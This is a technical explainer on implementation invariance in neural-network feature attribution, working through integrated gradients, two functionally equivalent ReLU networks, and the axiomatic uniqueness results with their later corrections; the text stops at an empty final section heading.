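# Implementation invariance in feature attribution, and networks that compute the same function differently

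## What feature attribution is, and how two networks can be equal in output

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number that represents how much the feature contributed to that output. If the input is a photograph, the features are its pixels, and people usually display the numbers as a heat map over the picture. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from an image-reading network might use such a map to check which part of the scan the diagnosis is based on.

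Implementation invariance is a condition that some researchers place on attribution methods: two networks that give equal outputs on all inputs must receive equal attributions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) named the condition in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and proposed it as one of two axioms that every attribution method should satisfy. The condition is disputed because two networks can reach equal outputs by different internal steps, and if both receive the same attributions, the attributions cannot show which steps a particular network takes.

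### A network as a function and as a graph

If we ignore its internal workings, a neural network is a function that takes numbers and returns numbers. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) experimented on Inception, an image classifier. Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and its output is a score for each of 1,000 kinds of object. An attribution explains one score at a time, so here a network is a function F that takes n numbers and returns one.

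On the inside there are many small steps. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, describes the usual building block, the neuron. A neuron multiplies each incoming value by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A popular choice for that last function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

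The rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Without the nonlinearity, the network would reduce to one weighted sum plus a constant, however many layers it had. Ye also distinguishes a network's architecture (which neurons there are, how they connect, and what nonlinear function each applies) from its parameters, which are the weights and biases learned in training.

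A computational graph is the network written out as a sequence of operations with their intermediate values. Computational graphs predate deep learning and can describe any numerical calculation. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey of how software computes derivatives, uses the function y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 5. The graph computes ln 2 = 0.693, then 2 × 5 = 10, then sin 5 = −0.959. It adds the first two to get 10.693, then subtracts the sine to get 11.652. Another graph could subtract the sine from the product first, which gives 10.959, and then add the logarithm to get the same 11.652. The two graphs compute the same function, but the intermediate value 10.693 occurs only in the first.

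The gradient of a function at a point is the list of its partial derivatives there, one per input. Each is the rate at which the output changes when that input alone moves by a tiny amount. In the example, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1/x₁ + x₂, which is 5.5 at this input, so raising x₁ from 2 to 2.01 raises y by about 0.055. Software usually finds a network's gradient by backpropagation, which works backwards through the graph from the output to the inputs and combines each operation's derivative by the chain rule. A ReLU has derivative 1 at positive numbers, 0 at negative ones, and none at zero, where its plot has a corner. Networks built from ReLUs have such corners too, but only on a vanishingly small part of the input space. Away from the corners, every graph of a function yields the same gradient, because a derivative depends only on how the output changes with the input.

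### Attributions and baselines

Attribution is easy for a linear model, and this case shows what the numbers are supposed to mean. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a plain-language account of the 2017 paper, begins with this case, where each feature's attribution is its coefficient times its value. For y = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 4 at the input (2, 1), the attributions are 6 and 2. Their sum, 8, is how much y increases from (0, 0) to (2, 1).

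So the simple recipe compares the input with one where every feature is zero. If the comparison is with (1, 1) instead, x₁ accounts for 3 and x₂ for nothing, because x₂ is the same in both inputs. The input used for comparison is called the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using one by arguing that when people blame something on a cause, they compare, at least implicitly, with what would have happened without it. For image networks, they use a black image as the baseline. For text networks, which represent each word as a vector of numbers, they use a vector of all zeros, although no actual word corresponds to it. They also advise choosing a baseline for which the network's score is close to zero. Attributions that satisfy a property they call completeness add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, so with such a baseline they divide nearly the whole score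 among the features.

They define attribution as follows. Let F be the function that a network represents, x the input and x′ the baseline, each with n features. An attribution of F(x) relative to x′ is a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to the output. The definition does not specify how to calculate these contributions, and "contribution" has no agreed meaning yet for models more complicated than a linear one. A deep network has no single row of coefficients to read off. The weights of the input layer cover only the beginning of the calculation, and, as Unofficial Google Data Science notes, those of the hidden layers do not belong to any space a person can interpret.

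### The networks f and g

A footnote in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* defines two networks F and G as functionally equivalent if and only if F(x) = G(x) for every input x. This includes inputs that no user would ever supply, so agreement on a test set is a much weaker condition.

Some pairs of equivalent networks come from rewriting an operation in one of them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) point out in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y. An engineer can therefore replace every operation that returns the larger of two numbers with a subtraction, a ReLU and an addition, without changing the network's outputs.

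The pair that the literature on the axiom started from is smaller. It comes from an appendix to the 2017 paper, and each network has two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

In Ye's terms, both networks can have the same architecture, in which two hidden ReLU neurons, one for each input, feed a ReLU output neuron with weights +1 and −1. They differ only in the location of their single bias of −1, which is on the output neuron in f and on the hidden neuron for x₁ in g. So f replaces negative values of x₁ with 0 and then subtracts 1, whereas g subtracts 1 from x₁ first and then replaces negative results with 0.

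To prove that the outputs are equal everywhere, write h and k for the values that reach the outer ReLU:

h = ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)

k = ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)

Then f = ReLU(h) and g = ReLU(k), and there are two cases.

- Suppose x₁ ≥ 1. Then ReLU(x₁) − 1 is x₁ − 1, and ReLU(x₁ − 1) is also x₁ − 1. So h = k, and therefore f = g.
- Suppose x₁ < 1. Then ReLU(x₁) is less than 1, so ReLU(x₁) − 1 is negative. Subtracting ReLU(x₂), which is never negative, leaves h below zero, and f = 0. In the other network ReLU(x₁ − 1) is 0, so k = −ReLU(x₂), which is zero or less, and g = 0 as well.

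These cases cover every pair of real numbers, so f and g are functionally equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same facts in a proof by contradiction. The outputs could differ only where ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) differ, which means x₁ < 1, and both outputs are zero there.

The intermediate values are another matter.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden neuron for x₁ in f | h | f | Hidden neuron for x₁ in g | k | g |
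|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At x₁ = 0, the value that reaches the outer ReLU is lower by 1 in f than in g, whatever x₂ is. Both networks still output zero, because the outer ReLU maps zero and all negative numbers to zero. At x₁ = 0.5, the hidden neuron for x₁ is active in f and inactive in g. At (3, 1), where h and k are equal, that neuron outputs 3 in f and 2 in g. The networks are equivalent only because of the outer ReLU. Without it, they would output h and k, which differ whenever x₁ < 1.

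With (0, 0) as the baseline and (3, 1) as the input, the output of both networks rises from 0 to 1, so completeness requires the attributions for the two features to add up to 1. The linear recipe fails this requirement when the gradient replaces the coefficients. At (3, 1) the gradient is (1, −1) for both networks, and multiplying it by the changes in the features gives 3 and −1, which add up to 2. The total is wrong because the function is flat for the first half of the straight line from baseline to input, and the gradient at the end of the line does not reflect that. A more elaborate method is needed, and not all such methods give f and g the same attributions.

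### The axiom

Let A(x, x′, F) stand for the attributions that a method A assigns to a network F at input x with baseline x′. Implementation invariance is then this condition on A:

If F(x) = G(x) for all x, then A(x, x′, F) = A(x, x′, G) for every input x and every baseline x′.

The equality on the right is between whole lists of attributions. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) states it feature by feature, requiring each feature's attribution to be the same for both models at all points. Before the property had its name, Sundararajan and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a network's functionality alone should ideally determine its attributions, and illustrated this with a different pair of equivalent networks.

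Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's version of the axiom requires an attribution method A to be "solely a function of the mathematical mapping" from the model's domain to its range. But their general definition of an attribution method already takes a mathematical function as its third argument. Read strictly, that definition makes the axiom impossible to violate, because two networks that compute the same function supply the same third argument. The axiom can exclude a method only if the third argument is the network itself, including its graph and parameters. Sundararajan and colleagues took much of their framework from the economics of cost-sharing, which studies how to divide the cost of a joint project among its participants. Economists work with the cost function directly, so the axiom holds without anyone stating it.

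A fair comparison also has to keep everything except the network fixed. An attribution of f relative to a black image may differ from one of g relative to a white image without violating the axiom. The method in *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) also relies on a causal graph of the features, and the paper explicitly requires that the graph and its mechanisms stay the same while only the model varies.

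Implementation invariance alone does not rule out useless methods, because it allows networks with different outputs to receive equal attributions. A method that assigned zero to every feature of every network would satisfy it.

There are three positions on how to explain pairs like f and g. The first is to attribute by the function alone. Sundararajan and colleagues take this view, and integrated gradients, the method they built to satisfy the axiom, assigns f and g the same numbers. The second is to use the network's structure, as propagation methods do. These pass a score backwards through the graph by a rule for each operation, and two of them, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, assign f and g different numbers at (3, 1). The third is that an explanation must follow the internal computation. For f and g, it would have to report whether the network subtracts 1 before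 or after the first ReLU. A list of contributions from x₁ and x₂ does not include this information, whether or not the lists for the two networks agree.

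## The case for attributing by the function alone, and integrated gradients

Feature attribution assigns credit or blame for a network's output to its input features. Sundararajan and colleagues base their 2017 defence of implementation invariance largely on this definition, which, they argue, does not refer to the network's internals. A change to the internals that leaves every output the same should therefore leave the attributions the same too.

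### Why the internals should not matter

The idea feels natural in cost-sharing, the branch of economics behind the framework. Suppose several towns pay for a reservoir whose cost depends on how much water each town orders. Each town's share should depend on how the orders affect the cost. A town could fairly complain if its bill went up because the accountant had added the same items in a different order.

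This argument is convincing if the question is about credit. It doesn't settle whether a doctor looking at a heat map is asking that question or asking how the network reached its answer.

Another reason to attribute by the function alone is that training can reach different weights that give the same function. This is possible because an architecture often has more parameters than it needs to represent a function. Which weights training reaches may depend on the random weights it started from, and Sundararajan and colleagues think it undesirable for attributions to differ because of this.

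We can easily change a network's weights without changing the function it computes, even if it has only one hidden neuron, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive number c. If we double the weight from x₁ into the hidden neuron of f, the network from the previous section, and halve the weight from that neuron to the output, the hidden neuron gives 6 instead of 3 at (3, 1). The network still outputs 1 there, and its output on every other input is also unchanged. Since c can be any positive number, infinitely many networks compute the same function as f. If a bank retrained its loan-scoring network and got a new one that computed the same function, every possible applicant would get the same score as before. An applicant whose explanation changed anyway would learn nothing from the change about how the bank treats her or anyone else.

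Rescaling is the easy case, because hardly anyone would say that the twins use different methods. The pair f and g is harder, because one network subtracts 1 after its first ReLU and the other subtracts it before. Training could reach either one, so in that sense the difference is accidental, but whether it is also unimportant depends on what people want the explanation for.

The remaining reason is mathematical. Gradients are already invariant, and the chain rule is why. Write u for an input, v for some intermediate value and w for the output. Then

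dw/du = dw/dv × dv/du

The variable v does not appear on the left side. Software may compute the derivative through v, as backpropagation does, but the result is the same as differentiating w with respect to u directly. In the rescaled neuron, for a positive input, backpropagation multiplies ½ (the outgoing weight) by 1 (the slope of the ReLU) by 2 (the incoming weight) and gets 1, because the halving and doubling cancel. In the original neuron it multiplies 1 by 1 by 1 and also gets 1.

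A method that uses a network only through its gradients with respect to the inputs is therefore implementation invariant. According to the 2017 paper, LRP and DeepLIFT are not invariant because they replace derivatives with differences over large steps, for which the chain rule does not hold in general. On this view, when those methods give f and g different attributions, the difference is a by-product of the arithmetic and was not meant to show where the network subtracts 1.

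Later papers mostly restate the case as a concern that details of the implementation can contaminate the attributions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn warn that without the axiom, the values may carry information about things like the architecture. *Explaining Explanations*, by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, says attributions should come from the model's actual decision surface rather than from "unimportant aspects of model structure". It also gives examples from methods that score pairs of features. Neural Interaction Detection uses the weights of a network's first layer, which can be very different in two networks that represent exactly the same function. Contextual decomposition violates the axiom because of how it splits up the biases.

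If a method satisfies implementation invariance and gives two networks different attributions for the same input and baseline, the networks must produce different outputs for some inputs, and an engineer can look for those inputs. With a method that violates the axiom, the engineer cannot tell whether the attributions differ because the networks behave differently or only because they were built differently.

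### Sensitivity(a), and why plain gradients fail it

Multiplying the gradient at the input by the change in each feature gives an attribution that is implementation invariant but violates the other axiom in the 2017 paper, Sensitivity(a). This axiom applies when an input and a baseline differ in exactly one feature and the network gives them different outputs. The method must then give that feature a nonzero attribution, because no other feature could have caused the difference in output.

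Sundararajan and colleagues show the failure with a network of one variable and one ReLU:

F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

This function rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1 because the ReLU outputs zero. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x is the only feature that could account for the change. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so gradient times change gives x an attribution of 0 × 2 = 0.

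This matters in practice because real networks are flat at real inputs. Unofficial Google Data Science describes a photograph that Inception labels "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961. Multiplying the gradient at the photograph by the pixel values and summing the results gives 0.000046, so the attributions account for almost none of the score. The brightest pixels on the resulting map lie below a bridge, well away from anything that looks relevant.

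In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues tested whether a network really uses the pixels with the largest gradients. In a photograph of a reflex camera, which Inception scored at 0.9938, those pixels lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. When they blacked out parts of those regions and ran the network again, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the regions did not matter to the classification. The gradients of the altered picture still fell mostly outside the camera. One photograph does not prove much, but they report seeing the same failure on others.

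They also measured how common flatness is. They took thirty random photographs from ImageNet, Inception's training set, and raised the brightness of each from black to normal. The score of the top label levelled off before full brightness in all thirty, and at about a fifth of full brightness in most. The raw scores levelled off too, as did the activity of the intermediate layers, so the cause cannot be only the softmax, the last step of the network, which turns raw scores into probabilities and squashes large values. In the deepest layer, which has 50,176 neurons, the vector of activity above 60 per cent brightness pointed in almost the same direction as at full brightness.

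They guess that this happens because gradients for important features are large early in training and fade once the network has learned those features well. If they are right, plain gradients are least informative about the predictions a network is most certain of.

### Integrated gradients

The brightness experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to collect gradients at brightness levels all the way from the black image to the photograph, not only at the photograph. The score has to rise somewhere along the way, and the gradients are large where it rises.

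Here is how this leads to a formula. Take the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. A number α between 0 and 1 marks the position on the line, and the point at α is x′ + α(x − x′). Along this line the output depends on α alone, so write

φ(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′))

At α = 0 this is F(x′), and at α = 1 it is F(x). The total change is the integral of the rate of change:

F(x) − F(x′) = ∫₀¹ φ′(α) dα

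When α increases a little, every feature moves at once, feature i at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, the rate of change of the output is a sum with one term per feature:

φ′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ, with the derivative taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′)

Put this sum into the integral, and integrate each term separately. The change in output is now a sum of n numbers, each of which belongs to one feature. These numbers are the integrated gradients:

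IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Each feature's attribution is its average gradient along the line, multiplied by the feature's change along it. Completeness follows from the derivation, which splits F(x) − F(x′) into these attributions, so they add up to that difference. The 2017 paper requires only that F be differentiable almost everywhere, which covers ReLU networks despite their corners.

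Integrated gradients satisfies both axioms. If the input and baseline differ in only one feature, every other feature has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets zero attribution. By completeness, the differing feature gets the whole change in output, so its attribution is nonzero whenever the output changes, as Sensitivity(a) requires. Implementation invariance holds because the formula depends on the network only through the gradients of its function. For example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has slope 1 from 0 to 1 and slope 0 from 1 to 2. The average slope is ½ and the feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the increase in output.

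Integrated gradients is not the only method that satisfies the two axioms. A much simpler one resets each feature to its baseline value in turn and records how much the output drops. It is invariant because it uses only outputs, and it satisfies Sensitivity(a) because, when only one feature differs from the baseline, resetting it restores the baseline. But on f at (3, 1), resetting x₁ lowers the output from 1 to 0, and resetting x₂ raises it from 1 to 2. The attributions are therefore 1 and −1, which add up to 0 even though the output is 1 higher than at the baseline. More generally, Sundararajan and colleagues note that the drop from removing a feature can be large or small depending on how the feature combines with the others. Suppose two features both equal 1 and have a baseline of 0. If the output is the smaller of the two, resetting either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the drops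 add up to 2. If the output is the larger of the two, resetting either one changes nothing, so the drops add up to 0.

So completeness narrows the choice of method. But integrating gradients along other paths from baseline to input would also give complete and invariant attributions, so favouring the straight line requires further axioms.

### The values for f and g

For the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1), the point at α on the line is (3α, α). Start with f. Its two hidden neurons output 3α and α, so the value that reaches the outer ReLU is

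h = 3α − 1 − α = 2α − 1

This is negative for α below ½, where the outer ReLU is off and the gradient of f is (0, 0). It is positive for α above ½, where all three ReLUs are on and the gradient is (1, −1), because the output neuron has weights +1 and −1.

In g, the hidden neuron for x₁ outputs ReLU(3α − 1), which is zero until α reaches ⅓. Up to that point, the outer ReLU receives k = 0 − α = −α. After that, it receives k = (3α − 1) − α = 2α − 1, the same value as in f.

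| Part of the line | Hidden neuron for x₁ in f | Hidden neuron for x₁ in g | Outer ReLU in f and in g | Gradient of f and of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α from 0 to ⅓ | on | off | off | (0, 0) |
| α from ⅓ to ½ | on | on | off | (0, 0) |
| α from ½ to 1 | on | on | on | (1, −1) |

The average gradient over the whole line is ½ × (0, 0) + ½ × (1, −1) = (½, −½) for both networks. Feature x₁ moved by 3 and x₂ by 1, so

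IG₁ = 3 × ½ = 1.5

IG₂ = 1 × (−½) = −0.5

The attributions add up to 1, which equals both f(3, 1) − f(0, 0) and g(3, 1) − g(0, 0). Each is half of what gradient times change gave.

The first row of the table shows a difference between the networks: for a third of the path, a neuron is on in f and off in g. In backpropagation, this neuron contributes a factor of 1 in f and 0 in g. Both factors are then multiplied by the slope of the outer ReLU, which is 0, so the gradients at the inputs are the same. The gradients along a path could distinguish f from g only if the two functions had different slopes somewhere on it, which is impossible because they are the same function.

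Changing the baseline changes the attributions. Both networks also output 0 at (1, 0), but the line from there to (3, 1) has no flat part. The gradient is (1, −1) throughout, so the attributions are 2 and −1, again the same for f and g. The method is thus quite sensitive to the baseline but unaffected by the implementation, and a user who wants stable explanations has to choose one baseline and keep it.

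### The sum used in practice

Nobody has a closed formula for the integral in a network like Inception. Software instead picks m evenly spaced points on the line, computes the gradient at each, and takes the average:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Approximating the integral with m steps takes m gradient computations per explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral. They recommend comparing the total of the attributions with the change in output, and taking more steps if they differ too much. The code that Unofficial Google Data Science published uses 50 steps by default. The complete program for Inception takes fewer than 70 lines.

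The small networks provide an example of the error. With an odd number of steps, no point falls exactly on the corner at α = ½, and slightly more than half of the points lie on the rising part.

| Steps m | Points with gradient (1, −1) | Attributions for f and for g | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | (1.8, −0.6) | 1.2 |
| 25 | 13 | (1.56, −0.52) | 1.04 |
| 101 | 51 | (1.515, −0.505) | 1.01 |
| 301 | 151 | (1.505, −0.502) | 1.003 |

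Here the error in the total is 1/m, so using five times as many steps divides it by five. *Causal Integrated Gradients* reports that, for a related method with 100 synthetic features, the gap in completeness is also inversely proportional to the number of steps.

Comparing totals is a good but incomplete check, because the total can be correct even when the attribution is too high for one pixel and too low for another.

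The table also shows equal attributions for f and g in every row, including the rows where the values are inaccurate. Invariance holds even before the sum converges. *Causal Integrated Gradients* proves this for its own method, and the same proof applies to integrated gradients. The points on the path do not depend on the network, which affects the sum only through its gradients at those points. Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients there, so their sums agree term by term for any number of steps.

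This kind of proof has become routine, but it depends on what the method uses to compute attributions. *IG2* (2024) presents a method that replaces the straight path with a curved one, built using gradients of an internal representation as well as of the output. The paper argues that those gradients do not depend on how the model is implemented before the representation layer. Changes in the earlier layers therefore leave the attributions unchanged as long as the representation stays the same. The argument does not cover two networks with equal outputs and different representations, so the method is invariant in a weaker sense than integrated gradients.

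### Tests against plain gradients

In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues compared integrated gradients with gradients at the image in several ways. In one test, they ranked the pixels of 150 random photographs by each method and blacked out the top 5,000, in batches of 100. The network's score fell further when they used the integrated gradients ranking. But they warn that the score might fall simply because the network has never seen photographs with blacked-out pixels.

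Another test used 100 photographs in which people had drawn a box around the object. Integrated gradients put a larger share of the attribution inside the box on 82 of them, and the average difference was 8.4 per cent. This too is imperfect evidence, since a network may have good reason to use the object's surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly, which also received attribution.

Perhaps the clearest example comes from a language model that gave the next word "than" a probability of 0.5307 after "the shareholders claimed more". Integrated gradients assigned 0.6609 to "more" and smaller amounts, some negative, to the other words, for a total of 0.5322. The plain gradient for "more" was −0.0009, which would suggest that the word made "than" very slightly less likely.

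These results support averaging along the line, but they provide little evidence for implementation invariance, because plain gradients also satisfy that axiom. Testing the axiom would require comparing integrated gradients with methods that violate it, such as DeepLIFT and its relatives. Sundararajan and colleagues chose not to include those methods, explaining that they were interested in techniques that need no access to the network's internals. These papers argue for the axiom based on what attributions ought to be, and they demonstrate that other methods break it. They do not show experimentally that invariant attributions serve people better.

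### What the method is meant to explain

In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues considered reading a network the way a programmer reads code, but wrote that this seems hard because deep networks spread their reasoning over many neurons. They preferred to probe the network with altered inputs, hoping this would trigger all of its internal workings. They speculated that as the input grows from the baseline, the various ReLUs switch on one after another, and the line passes through most of the events that contribute to the output.

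For f and g, the line does pass through them. At α = ⅓, a neuron in g switches on, but this doesn't affect the attributions, because only events that change the slope of the output can.

In one place, the same paper goes further than this allows. It speculates, from the gradients at successive brightness levels, that Inception first recognises distinctive features to make an initial prediction and then refines it with weaker patterns. But the observed sequence runs from dark images to bright ones and depends only on the function, so any equivalent network would show the same sequence, whatever the order of its computation.

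Attributions of this kind can nevertheless lead an engineer to a design fault. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. They noticed that several carbon atoms had the same attribution, 0.0043, although one was bonded to an oxygen atom and another was not, which made little chemical sense. The attributions showed that the function treated the atoms alike, but the researchers had to look at the architecture to find out why. The network had only one convolution layer, too few to combine information about an atom with information about its neighbours.

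Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge such limits at the end of the 2017 paper. They say they have made some progress on the relative importance of input features, but have not addressed the interactions between features or the logic the network employs. They hope to help with debugging a network's input-output behaviour. Unofficial Google Data Science adds that the method explains one input at a time and gives no direct understanding of the network as a whole.

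An interaction between features, unlike a network's logic, is a property of the function, so a method can capture it and still obey the axiom. *Explaining Explanations* illustrates this with exclusive or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is on. The function x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ behaves this way on zeros and ones. With the baseline (0, 0), the integrated gradients at (1, 1) are both 0, the same as at the baseline itself. The paper introduces Integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients again, to the attributions themselves, to measure how much each feature affects the other's attribution. At (1, 1), each feature gets 0.5 for its own effect, and the interaction of −1, split into two equal entries of −0.5, cancels them. At (0, 0), all four entries are 0, so Integrated Hessians distinguishes the two cases.

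ReLU networks have second derivatives of zero away from their corners, so the method first replaces every ReLU with a smooth curve called SoftPlus, (1/β) × ln(1 + e^(βz)), which gets closer to the ReLU as β grows. Because this changes the individual operations in the graph, networks that computed the same function can compute different ones after smoothing. With β = 10, the smoothed f outputs about 0.000005 at (0, 0), and the smoothed g outputs about 0.041. The axiom still holds, but it applies to the smoothed functions, which are no longer the same for f and g. The difference shrinks toward zero as β increases.

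Integrated gradients also cannot reveal a network's logic, but for a different reason. Using more steps, other paths or higher derivatives would still give the same results for f and g, as long as the method is applied to those functions themselves.

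## What the uniqueness theorems for integrated gradients prove

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues made two uniqueness claims to justify choosing the straight line over other paths. The first was that only methods that integrate gradients along a path satisfy a certain set of axioms. The second was that, among those paths, only the straight line also satisfies symmetry. Neither claim holds as stated, and later papers repaired both by adding axioms.

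The argument starts with implementation invariance. A method for explaining networks could use the weights, the number of layers or anything else about the graph. If it satisfies the axiom, these affect its attributions only through the function the network computes, so we can treat it as a method for functions. Economists who study cost-sharing had worked on such methods for decades. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the cost-sharing version of integrated gradients in 1974, and Eric Friedman proved the theorem behind the claim about paths in 2004. These results concern functions, so they don't apply to a method that gives different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

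### The axioms and the path methods

Besides implementation invariance and completeness, the two claims use three axioms.

- **Dummy**, which the 2017 paper calls Sensitivity(b): if the function a network computes does not depend on a feature, that feature gets zero.
- **Linearity**: if a third network outputs aF + bG, its attributions are a times those of F plus b times those of G.
- **Symmetry**: suppose swapping two features never changes the output. If they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

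Dummy and linearity, worded this way, already imply implementation invariance. A network can run f and g side by side and subtract g's output from f's. This combined network outputs zero on every input, so by dummy both features get zero attribution. By linearity, those zeros are the attributions of f minus the attributions of g, so f and g must have the same attributions. The argument works for any equivalent pair. Anyone who rejects implementation invariance therefore has to reject or reword dummy or linearity too. For example, dummy could be reworded to require zero only for a feature that has no connection to the output in the graph. The argument would then fail, because the combined network connects x₁ to its output.

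A path method starts from a curve γ(t) that runs from the baseline at t = 0 to the input at t = 1. It credits each feature with the change in output that the feature's own movement produces:

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂xᵢ × γᵢ′(t) dt

Integrated gradients is the case where γ is a straight line. For f at (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), another path changes x₁ first, which raises the output from 0 to 2, and then x₂, which lowers it to 1. The attributions to x₁ and x₂ are then 2 and −1. If x₂ changes first, the output stays at 0, and changing x₁ then raises it to 1, so the attributions are 1 and 0. The straight line gives 1.5 and −0.5. Each path gives the same attributions for g as for f, and each pair adds up to 1.

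"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) claims that path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

### Detours that satisfy the axioms

The claim about path methods is supported only by a reference to Friedman, without a proof. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) compares the setting of Friedman's theorem with that of neural networks and shows that the theorem's setting is much narrower.

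| | Cost-sharing in Friedman's theorem | Attribution for an image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Raising one feature | never lowers the cost | can raise or lower the score |
| Smoothness | continuous derivatives | corners allowed |
| Baseline | zero | any image |
| Attributions | never negative | positive or negative |

In his setting, Friedman proved that the methods satisfying completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods. A path is monotone if no feature reverses direction between the baseline and the input. The class must include averages because an average of methods that satisfy these axioms also satisfies them.

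Outside that setting, paths with detours also satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. Lundstrom and colleagues take the function x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), and follow a path through (0, 1) and (1, 1). Raising x₂ first doesn't change the output. Raising x₁ then increases it by 1, and lowering x₂ again reduces it by 1. The attributions are therefore 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, even though x₂ is 0 in both the baseline and the input. A monotone path would attribute 0 to both inputs, because x₂ would stay at 0 throughout.

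A non-monotone path can even break Sensitivity(a), which the 2017 paper says follows from completeness. The function x₁(1 − x₂) rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 0), and only x₁ differs between the two points, so Sensitivity(a) requires x₁ to get a nonzero attribution. But a path that raises x₂ to 1, then raises x₁ to 1, then lowers x₂ back to 0 gives x₁ an attribution of 0 and x₂ an attribution of 1, because x₁ has no effect while x₂ equals 1. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that completeness implies Sensitivity(a) for monotone paths but not in general.

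Longer detours can give more extreme attributions. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the path can circle the unit square clockwise any number of times before it takes the straight line. Each lap adds 1 to the attribution of x₁ and subtracts 1 from that of x₂, so after 100 laps the attributions are 100.5 and −99.5. They still add up to 1, and they are the same for every network that computes the product.

To exclude such methods, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature get a negative attribution if moving any feature from its baseline value toward its input value never lowers the output. This lets them recover Friedman's result for functions with continuous derivatives. Such a function has bounded slopes on a bounded range of inputs, so they can add a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases, like a cost. Friedman's theorem applies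 to the sum, and by linearity, subtracting the linear function's attributions gives those of the original function. They also extend the result to networks with ReLU and max operations, provided that the paths in the average do not run along the corners these operations create.

It was still an open question in 2022 whether the original four axioms allow anything besides averages of paths, with detours included.

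### Curved paths that preserve symmetry

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, proved part of the claim that only the straight line preserves symmetry. If two features start at the same value and end at the same value, a strictly monotone path preserves symmetry for all suitable functions only if it keeps the two features equal throughout. But the axiom doesn't constrain features whose start or end values differ, so a path from (0, 0) to (3, 1) can bend in any way.

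Lerma and Lucas give a formula for a path that is straight when the axiom applies and curved otherwise. They say that it is monotone, but from (0, 0) to (3, 1) it starts by lowering both features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a path without this flaw:

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

For the product x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0), both this path and the straight line used by integrated gradients attribute 0.5 to each feature at (1, 1). At (1, 0.5), this path attributes 0.4 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂, whereas integrated gradients attributes 0.25 to each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger symmetry axiom, which compares features with different values by swapping them in both the input and the baseline, but found another path method that satisfies it.

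These curves were constructed only to refute a theorem, and Lerma and Lucas see no reason to use theirs in practice. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) changes the path to reduce noise in the attributions. At each point, it moves the features with the smallest partial derivatives, excluding those that have already reached their final values. The paper proves that the method preserves symmetry by showing that two symmetric features with equal values have equal partial derivatives and so always move together. The theorems do not cover this method because its path depends on the function being explained, and they consider only paths determined by the input and the baseline. The method also does not guarantee linearity, since F, G and F + G may each have a different path. It still satisfies implementation invariance, because equivalent networks produce the same path.

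### Where the gradient does not exist

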